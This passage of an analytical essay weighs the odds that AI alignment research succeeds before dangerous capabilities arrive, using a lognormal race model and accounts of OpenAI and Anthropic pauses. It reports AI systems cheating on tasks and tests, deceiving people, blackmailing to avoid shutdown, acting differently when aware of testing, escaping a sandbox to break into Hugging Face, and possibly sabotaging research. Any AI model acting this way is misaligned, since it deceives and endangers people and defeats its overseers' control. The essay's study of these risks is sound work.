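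Hubinger gives a partial record of how the threats have changed. In early 2024 he saw a 5 to 10 percent chance that scaling up a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text, would cause a catastrophic problem. By late 2025 he had lowered that to between 1 and 5 percent, because larger models had not become misaligned in that way. He had put the risk higher, at 20 to 25 percent, for training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which might reward them for seeking money and power. As of late 2025, he thought developers had not yet done enough of that training to find out whether it causes such a problem.

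Finally, alignment researchers may not be able to keep trying until they succeed. NASA was able to continue after a launch pad fire killed three astronauts, and it still reached the Moon. Scientists often correct mistakes by testing ideas repeatedly, as physicists did when they gave up the belief that light travels through a substance called the ether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this doesn't work if the test is releasing a system that may be dangerous, because the first serious mistake could leave no chance to try again.

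It may also be hard to tell in advance how much danger there is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes scenarios where existing methods are nearly enough, where success takes a great deal of work, and where the problem can't be solved. It warns that the worst scenario might look like the best until very powerful systems exist.

### Reasons to expect better

Most of the breakthrough programs had to reach a threshold before they were much use. A vaccine that prevents 31 percent of infections is not good enough to sell, and a fusion plant that consumes more power than it makes is useless. Partial progress on alignment can be much more useful. A model that is only fairly trustworthy can still do useful research if its developers make it hard for the model to cause damage. Hubinger counts such precautions, which researchers call control, as a second layer of defense that could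 provide more time. Safety in other industries usually comes from many layers of precautions rather than one discovery.

But partial progress helps only if it reduces the largest dangers. Training a model never to give rude answers would be partial progress, but it would not make a system that secretly sought power any safer.

Alignment researchers also get feedback unusually quickly. A large vaccine trial takes years, while AI companies release new models every few months and researchers can test them within days. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes how worried he was in early 2025, when several models cheated on programming tasks or deceived people in tests. By November, newer Claude models behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior from another and a third judges the result. After fairly simple changes to training, one kind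 of misbehavior, including blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to nearly zero in tests.

The models had sometimes noticed they were being tested, which could make them look better than they were. Leike reports that Anthropic removed training data that had caused much of this awareness. The resulting model was less aware of tests and better behaved, so he thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

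This is the best evidence that alignment may beat its base rate. A reader who replied to Hubinger's essay went further, arguing that developers can use today's well-aligned models to monitor the next generation, then use that generation to monitor the one after it. But Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", and he shares Hubinger's worry about models whose work people can't follow. The quick feedback would be much less useful with such models.

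### Can AI do the research?

The strongest reason to set aside the historical base rate is that none of the earlier programs could have machines do the research. Leike argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves, but only to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have solved the rest of the problem, the AI could too, and many copies of it could work at once.

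Leike also thinks current models are already close. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code at Anthropic and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. It may lack good judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, but he says choosing them takes up only a very small part of researchers' time. A model could also make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas and repeating the most promising experiments.

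Two experiments support him. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the same kind of test as OpenAI's Superalignment team, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two people spent seven days improving four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and scored 0.97, for about $18,000.

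Claude's best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (0.94), but less well on new coding tasks (0.47). It made no statistically significant difference when the researchers tried it on a full-size commercial model. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. They said they had deliberately chosen a problem with a single, objective score, which most alignment problems don't have.

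The second experiment came closer to real alignment work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that in August 2026 Claude found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. It closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the models' original scores and perfect scores. The improvements carried over to tests Claude had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers closed 20 percent.

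That comparison favors Claude, because it could test and revise its ideas more than 150 times, whereas the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise theirs. But running that many cheap attempts is much of the advantage of using AI. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to align an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4 percent of the records it checked.

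Critics accept that AI can do experiments like these. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about work that has no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a much more capable model. Even an AI that isn't sabotaging the research may make mistakes that reviewers miss. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain after training will tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them.

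The critics' other main argument is that passing several checks is weaker evidence of safety when copies of the same AI designed them all. Suppose a developer runs four checks, each with a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. But if copies of the same AI designed all four, and there is a 5 percent chance that they share a blind spot that makes every check fail, the chance of missing the model is about 5 percent, over 30 times as high. Human researchers share blind spots too, but they have different training and often work for rival groups that try to prove one another wrong.

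Hubinger calls automating alignment research a very good plan but gives several reasons not to rely on it. The AI that does the research has to be aligned first, which may require solving some of the hard problems. People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask for or whether the answers are any good. And a company in a race may not be able to wait for the AI to finish.

Leike admits that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI better on tasks that are hard to judge, and made little progress. He doubts this will be fatal, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several parts of alignment and may be able to do the same for other parts.

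The two sides are closer than they may seem. In the full account of the August experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite Bowkis and colleagues and say their own task was comparatively safe to automate because they used a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix worked. The two sides still disagree about how much of alignment research can be turned into tasks of this kind.

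*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work into three types. Running experiments is the easiest to automate, and AI companies will get much of it without special effort because it takes nearly the same skills as improving AI in general. Making a particular system safer, for example by using AI to inspect its training data, is closer to engineering. Conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AI could do the conceptual work well, the problem would be more or less solved.

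### How much could AI's help change the odds?

Suppose AI does the checkable part of alignment research ten times as fast as people, but can't speed up the rest. If the rest is 10 percent of the work, as Leike's remarks might suggest, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes about five times as fast. If the rest is half of the work, the job takes 0.55 of the original time, so it goes less than twice as fast. How researchers spend their time now may be a poor guide to how large the rest is, since they spend more time on problems they know how to work on.

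In one version of his model, Davidson counts percentage increases in a field's total effort instead of years. Suppose alignment's total effort used to grow by 10 percent a year and AI now makes it double every year. Each year then counts as about seven of the earlier years, so the next four count as about 28. The chance of solving alignment in those four years rises from about 1 percent to 8 percent on the conservative estimate, and from 5 percent to 27 percent on the optimistic one.

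Such a large improvement would justify an estimate above the historical range for success on time. But this assumes AI's work counts fully toward every part of the problem. If success also depends on conceptual work that AI can't speed up, and that work is as hard as Davidson's class suggests, the chance of finishing it in four years is still only 1 to 5 percent, however quickly the experiments go.

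## How likely is alignment research to finish before dangerous capabilities arrive?

Whether alignment research finishes in time depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive, so researchers could meet their deadline and still be too late, or miss it by several years and still be in time. Nobody knows either date, so one way to answer the question is to treat both as uncertain and estimate the probability that the research finishes first.

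### The race model

Let T_A be the number of years until alignment research is good enough to make it safe to go ahead, and let T_C be the number of years until dangerous capabilities arrive. Alignment research may never succeed, so let q be the chance that it eventually does.

The model also needs a probability distribution for each of the times. A bell curve works badly because it can assign probability to dates that have already passed. In *Safety timelines*, an early model of this kind from 2022, the research group Apart Research assumed that the date of a solution to alignment followed a bell curve centered on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years. That curve gives a 7 percent chance that somebody had solved alignment before 2022.

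A lognormal distribution avoids this problem. It assumes that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so the time can't be negative, and taking more than twice the median is exactly as likely as taking less than half of it. This suits projects whose delays people measure as multiples. If the two times are independent, the chance that alignment comes first is

q × Φ((ln m_C − ln m_A) / √(s_A² + s_C²)).

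Here m_A and m_C are the medians of the two times, the spreads s_A and s_C are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the times, and ln is the natural logarithm. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50 percent. The numerator is alignment's expected lead, and the denominator is the combined uncertainty about the two dates.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stated medians are four years for alignment and five for dangerous capabilities, both spreads are 0.5, and alignment is certain to succeed eventually. A spread of 0.5 means the true time has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the median, which for alignment is between 2.4 and 6.6 years. The fraction is 0.223/0.707, or 0.32, and Φ(0.32) is about 62 percent. So even if both forecasts are unbiased and alignment's median is a year earlier, there is about a 38 percent chance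 that dangerous capabilities arrive first.

Past research programs suggest that ambitious programs take 1.5 to 4 times as long as forecast and have a 20 to 60 percent chance of ever succeeding. The table applies some of these figures to alignment.

| Case | Alignment median | Capabilities median | q | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts as stated | 4 years | 5 years | 1 | 62% |
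| Alignment takes 1.5 times as long | 6 years | 5 years | 1 | 40% |
| Alignment takes twice as long | 8 years | 5 years | 1 | 25% |
| Twice as long, and may never succeed | 8 years | 5 years | 0.5 | 13% |
| Alignment takes four times as long | 16 years | 5 years | 1 | 5% |
| Twice as long, and capabilities come early | 8 years | 3 years | 1 | 8% |

The delay factor and q don't count the same problem twice, because delay factors come only from projects that finished. The chance that alignment research finishes first falls below 50% if it takes more than 1.25 times as long as forecast. Even large engineering projects typically have longer delays than that.

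The chance that alignment research finishes first depends only on the ratio of the medians, so the last row also applies to a more hopeful alignment forecast paired with a shorter capabilities forecast. If the median is four years for alignment research, with no delay, and a year and a half for dangerous capabilities, the chance is again 8 percent. Dangerous capabilities could arrive even sooner on the *AI 2027* team's current forecast.

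If both spreads were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the 25 percent chance would rise to 37 percent, and the 62 percent chance would fall to 56 percent. Greater uncertainty makes whichever side is expected to finish later more likely to finish first.

### When AI speeds up both sides

The formula assumes that the two dates are independent. A reader objected to the same assumption in *Safety timelines*, and the point was conceded in reply. The most obvious link is that faster AI progress could bring both dates forward. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to think alignment research depends on the most advanced AI: researchers need very capable systems to study, and such systems can do some of the research. Leike, who expects AI to do much of the research, warns in *Alignment is not solved* that the same automation could make capabilities improve much faster and leave little time to align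 superintelligence.

One can represent this link with a correlation, ρ, between the logarithms of the two times. The denominator becomes √(s_A² + s_C² − 2ρs_As_C). If both spreads are 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the denominator from 0.71 to 0.50. If the median time is eight years for alignment and five for dangerous capabilities, the chance that alignment finishes first then falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent.

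Alignment is behind in this case, so it finishes first only if it has good luck that capability research doesn't share. If better AI tools made everyone work twice as fast, the medians would fall to four years for alignment and two and a half for capabilities, and alignment would still take 1.6 times as long. The more of their uncertainty the two sides share, the less of it can change which finishes first. With a correlation of 1 and equal spreads, alignment would always take 1.6 times as long and never finish first. Correlation helps whichever side is ahead. If the median were four years for alignment and five for capabilities, a correlation of 0.5 would raise alignment's chance of finishing first from 62 percent to 67.

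The correlation could also be negative, for instance if companies speed up capability research by taking people and computing power away from alignment. With a correlation of −0.5, the 25 percent chance would become 29 percent if alignment's median date stayed the same. But such a transfer would probably also push that date back, which would lower the chance.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could slow capability research, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. If so, anyone who doubles the median time for alignment should also lengthen the median time for capabilities. Moving the capabilities median from five years to six would raise the chance that alignment finishes first from 25 percent to 34 percent, before allowing for any correlation. But this delay occurs only when misalignment makes a system less useful, so a system that does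 excellent research while hiding its aims wouldn't slow capability research.

### What AI-assisted research would have to achieve

With a median of eight years for alignment research and five for dangerous capabilities, AI would have to make alignment research 1.6 times as fast to restore even odds. This would bring its median down to five years, and it assumes that alignment is certain to succeed eventually and that capabilities get no extra help. The required speedup grows if the help comes late. If it starts after two years, researchers have six years of work left and three years to do it in, so they must work twice as fast. If it starts after four years, they must do four years of work in one.

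The speedup that alignment research needs also grows if AI speeds up capability research. METR's figures for Anthropic suggested that AI was making capabilities improve about 1.7 times as fast as before. If the five-year forecast didn't allow for that, capabilities would arrive in about 2.9 years, and alignment research would need to go 2.7 times as fast (1.6 × 1.7).

Some of the work may not speed up at all. If AI can't help with a tenth of it, that tenth still takes 0.8 of the eight years. To finish in 2.9 years, researchers would then have to do the other 7.2 years of work in 2.1 years, about 3.4 times as fast. If AI can't help with half of the work, that half alone takes four years, so researchers couldn't finish in 2.9 years however much AI sped up the rest.

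All of these figures assume that alignment will eventually succeed. If the chance of eventual success, q, is 0.5, no speedup can give alignment better than even odds of finishing first. If q is 0.8, alignment needs a median of about four years for even odds, so AI would have to double the pace of alignment research even if it didn't speed up capabilities. AI could also raise q by finding approaches that people would have missed. For a problem that may have no solution within reach, this could matter more than speed.

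Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, expects alignment to need many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following people's intentions. He argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that one clever idea from an AI won't be enough. He also thinks developers shouldn't wait for AI to solve the problem, since companies will meanwhile use AI for increasingly consequential work, including capability research.

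### Does alignment have a finish line?

The race model assumes that alignment will be sufficient from some date onward. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no such date exists. People's values conflict and change, and widespread use of AI may change them. Facts about the world change as well. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related kind of binding, and the same help becomes dangerous, although the AI has not changed.

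Großmann also cites mathematical results implying that no general procedure can certify that a complex AI system will behave well in every situation. He argues that even if every system were aligned, many of them together could cause harm through competition or the way institutions respond to them.

His mathematical argument weakens the race model least. He acknowledges that the results describe the worst case and that developers may be able to check a restricted system or a narrow property. The model requires only that alignment be sufficient, and people accept many technologies without proof that they can't fail. His argument about change is harder to answer, because a method that was sufficient in 2028 might not be in 2030. His point about many systems acting together challenges the assumption that success at alignment makes it safe to go ahead, regardless of when that success comes.

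Safety may also come in degrees. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the chance of building an aligned system rises with time spent on safety research, but with diminishing returns. For instance, if five years of research gave a 50 percent chance and each further five years halved the remaining risk, ten years would give 75 percent and fifteen would give 87.5. Stopping at any of these points would leave disaster possible but not certain.

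*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model in which capabilities and safety both keep advancing. Disaster is possible whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and it becomes more likely the further ahead they are. For example, suppose both start level, and capabilities advance by one unit a year and safety by 0.6, so the gap grows by 0.4 units a year. If each unit of gap adds a risk of 5 percent a year, the accumulated risk after *t* years is 0.05 × 0.4 × *t*²/2, and the chance of a disaster is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*²). That is 22 percent after five years and 63 percent after ten. If safety advanced by 0.8 units a year instead, the chances would be 12 percent and 39 percent. Safety research would still lose in the race model, but its faster progress would make disaster much less likely over those ten years.

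Fudenberg and Koh built their model to study when rival companies would hold back, so they treat the speed of safety research as fixed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) instead treats safety research as building up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. He takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its worked example, AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts at virtually every mental task in 18 months, and there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of it during that time.

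In Gan's scenario, a company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. Safety knowledge would have to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, or halve it 5.8 times, to bring it down to roughly 1 percent a month. If the company spent all of its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 months, almost all of the 18 months. That would leave no computing power for customers or capability research.

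A company could do much less than this and still reduce the risk substantially. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates what would happen if a company moved more computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start, without delaying any capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent under more optimistic assumptions. The extra research roughly halves the cumulative hazard in both cases. These results depend on a guess about how productive safety research is, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

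### A race for every generation

Alignment methods might also work for one generation of models and fail on the next. In 2025, Anthropic described an approach that treats alignment as a task to repeat. Developers audit a model several times during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans.

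On this view, each generation brings a new race between alignment work and the generation's arrival. Suppose each generation takes a median of 12 months to arrive, and the work to align it takes a median of six months for the first generation, rising by one month with each generation after that. Suppose also that both times have a spread of 0.5 and that the races are independent.

| Generation | Alignment median | Chance that alignment is ready in time | Chance that it has been ready every time |
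|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 84% | 84% |
| Second | 7 months | 78% | 65% |
| Third | 8 months | 72% | 47% |
| Fourth | 9 months | 66% | 31% |
| Fifth | 10 months | 60% | 18% |

Alignment is more likely than not to win each of the five rounds, but has only an 18 percent chance of winning all of them. For an even chance of winning all five, it would need about an 87 percent chance in each.

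But a lost round may not be a disaster. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he expected current methods to be enough, thinks researchers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. How often people can recover from a failure matters at least as much as how often they fail. In the example, the chance of getting through all five rounds would be 87 percent if one lost round in ten were irrecoverable, and 46 percent if half were.

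A record without serious problems is only moderate evidence about whether alignment research will finish in time. Amodei expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because far more actions become possible, including ways to deceive people. If he is right, five generations of AI systems with only small problems would be weak evidence about the sixth.

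The rounds are also unlikely to be independent. If a method works on one generation, it will probably work on the next, so multiplying the chances of success in each round gives too low an overall estimate. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that AI systems could become able to sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. A misaligned model that nobody noticed in the second round could then cause the third, fourth and fifth to fail too.

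This danger grows if each AI system designs its successor. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about how such a process might turn out. One attempt at such a framework is EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, which simulates two changing populations of AI workers, one cooperative and one uncooperative. The outcome depends on how readily each population spreads, how often developers accidentally produce uncooperative systems, how much misbehavior people catch, and how quickly they fix it. In a good outcome, the uncooperative share stays low forever. Modeling the problem this way is more realistic than assuming a single finish line, but it requires estimates of several quantities that nobody has measured well.

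### What do researchers expect?

Few people have published a probability that alignment will come first. *Safety timelines* calculated a 59 percent chance that a solution would arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people. It compared its forecast for alignment, centered on 2037, with a forecast for a weak form of AGI from the prediction website Metaculus. But 2037 came from a London meeting of fourteen people, only a few of whom had any date in mind, so the result is weak evidence about the real odds.

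Metaculus users were far more pessimistic about the same milestone. In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 211 forecasters collectively gave a 1 percent chance that anyone would solve the problem before weak AGI. The question covered alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI can do, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*. The forecast now seems dated, because weak AGI is a much lower bar than the dangerous capabilities people now worry about. The problem could also remain unsolved at that point without causing a catastrophe.

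*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers. Asked whether they agreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, they most often answered "somewhat disagree".

More recent estimates are mostly about catastrophe. Irving gives his own in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports Paul Christiano's, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's and Marcus Williams's. The other three estimates come from Transformer.

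| Person | Outcome | Chance | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | Everyone dies | About 50% | No date given |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | AI takeover | 10%; near 50% | Within one year; within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps |
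| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | No date given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Over 10% | Within ten years |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | 7% | With international cooperation and heavy investment in safety |
| David Dalrymple, ARIA | Human extinction | 5–8% | Even with no further progress on alignment |

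These estimates of catastrophe can't be used directly in the race model. If late alignment is the only route to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that alignment is late times the chance that late alignment leads to catastrophe. Irving's 50 percent then implies at least a 50 percent chance that alignment is late. Dalrymple's estimate, which had been 40 to 50 percent before January 2026, assumes no further progress. He must therefore think that existing methods are nearly sufficient or that people would usually survive without sufficient ones. Hubinger's estimate is lower than Irving's, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

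None of these people has a track record on questions like this, and Irving says his figure isn't precise. He expects the most basic disagreements to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. Asking more experts may not help much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys can attract unrepresentative experts and are sensitive to wording. In one 2025 survey it describes, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

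The estimates may disagree less than they appear to, because they are based on different responses to the danger. Williams gives 70 percent assuming that nobody regulates or slows AI, while Greenblatt gives 7 percent assuming a large international effort. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

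## What should a plan do if alignment research may be late?

Suppose a company expects alignment research to succeed by the end of 2027. If it schedules the training of a dangerous model for 2028 based on that forecast, and the research is two years late, it will have to improvise when it has the most to lose by stopping. It could instead decide now what evidence would show that the research has worked, and wait to train the model until it has that evidence.

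Aviation works in the second way. Aircraft makers often miss their delivery dates, but regulators don't let a new airliner carry passengers until it has passed its tests, so a bad forecast mostly costs money.

A conditional plan needs a test, a date for applying it, and a default for unclear results. The default matters especially for alignment because alignment research can fail without anyone noticing. If unclear evidence counts as a pass, the plan is hardly safer than one that assumes success.

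### Anthropic's changing condition

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared policies from several AI companies and found that they set conditions for halting development if a company's protections are too weak for the risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a fairly strict condition for training and deploying models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company could train or deploy a model that posed catastrophic risks only if safeguards reduced those risks to a level it considered acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic split the policy into steps it would take itself and broader proposals for the whole industry, and said it would not commit to carrying out the proposals alone.

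The older condition gave outsiders more to rely on, but only if Anthropic would have kept it once keeping it became expensive. A company can change a policy it wrote itself, so its promise to stop is also a forecast of its own behavior, as was OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI first paused because its agents had escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because of early evidence about its Astra model's hacking ability. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

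Some work remained on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI would not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller ones provided more evidence of alignment. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

The second pause began on September 20, when an agent exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, by which time it had added blocks at two independent layers. Customers could still use ChatGPT, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), and OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened.

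During that pause, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also reports that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied with how it balanced persistence against unauthorized behavior.

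OpenAI ended both pauses when it thought it could contain its models, not because alignment research had succeeded. Nor had either pause begun because the research had missed a date. Relying on containment is a reasonable response to late alignment research, and OpenAI has since made it a policy. In November it said that developers could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it would depend mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. But 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment once employees or customers use a model outside the isolated systems. Containment can therefore allow more time for research on a model, but it can't make the model safe to release widely.

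OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer would then need evidence to continue, whereas without such a rule it can continue until someone finds a reason to stop.

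OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not yet require them. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The review can stop a dangerous model only if the reviewers are willing to reject a weak argument from their colleagues.

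### Anthropic's slowdown

In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, recounts that Amodei had changed his mind because AI was helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by governments and industry, and coordination with China.

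Amodei (2026) went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

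Anthropic also promised an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei adds that he believes people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition depends on how the company's leaders judge their own chances, the kind of judgment that has most often been too optimistic in other fields.

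Critics doubt that any of this is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that even a 14-day wait for each of six model generations would add only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence and that Amodei asserts but doesn't show that good choices can make the risks very small.

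Others question the company's motives. When Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow AI earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't think the call was genuine. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, though it doesn't show that the delay was insincere.

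### How much would a delay help?

The race model gives a rough estimate of how much such delays help. If alignment research takes eight years instead of the forecast four, and dangerous capabilities have a median arrival time of five years, alignment has a 25 percent chance of finishing first. Delaying capabilities until their median is eight years raises that chance to 50 percent. The table also shows the shorter delays that Anthropic has adopted or proposed.

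| Delay to dangerous capabilities | Capabilities median | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 25% |
| Six weeks, once | 5.1 years | 26% |
| 14 days for each of six generations | 5.2 years | 27% |
| 60–90 days for each of six generations | 6.0–6.5 years | 34–38% |
| Three years | 8 years | 50% |

These chances apply only if alignment research continues at full speed and eventually succeeds, and if every leading developer accepts the delay. Waiting would probably help less than the table shows, because developers could keep using people and older AI systems to improve their models in the meantime.

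Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about its effect on Anthropic's competitive position. But by this estimate, it raises the chance that alignment research is ready in time by about one percentage point, and a delay has to last years to change the odds much.

### Would rivals just carry on?

The most common objection to slowing down is that someone else won't. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for three years while its rivals continue, dangerous capabilities arrive only about three months later. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when it said that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*).

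A joint pause would be more effective but harder to arrange, because several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped too. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", which makes cheating tempting. Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies may find it hard to agree.

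OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not specified where the threshold lies or how to pass.

The objection that a company pausing alone would merely lose its place is strong against a long pause but weaker against shorter ones. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, and Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei also says that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices once job candidates start to ask for them. If so, a company that pauses alone might persuade others to follow. Nobody has tested this with a pause long enough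 to matter.

### Does alignment research need better models?

Another objection to a pause is that it would also slow alignment researchers, who depend on advanced models. Amodei has argued that people who called for a pause in 2023 were too early. He wrote that studying the alignment risks of the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That comparison is a reason not to have paused in 2023, but a weak reason not to pause now. Current models can deceive people, attack computer systems and do some alignment research. During a pause, researchers could study those models and would have more time for the conceptual work that AI can't yet speed up. They might still miss problems that appear only in more capable systems. Ideally, a pause would begin when models are capable enough to learn from but not yet dangerous, but nobody can identify that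 point precisely.

The design of a pause also affects whether alignment research can continue. Anthropic's waiting period bars staff from using a new model for capability research but lets them use it for alignment. A complete stop to evaluation, such as OpenAI's in September, can also delay alignment researchers.

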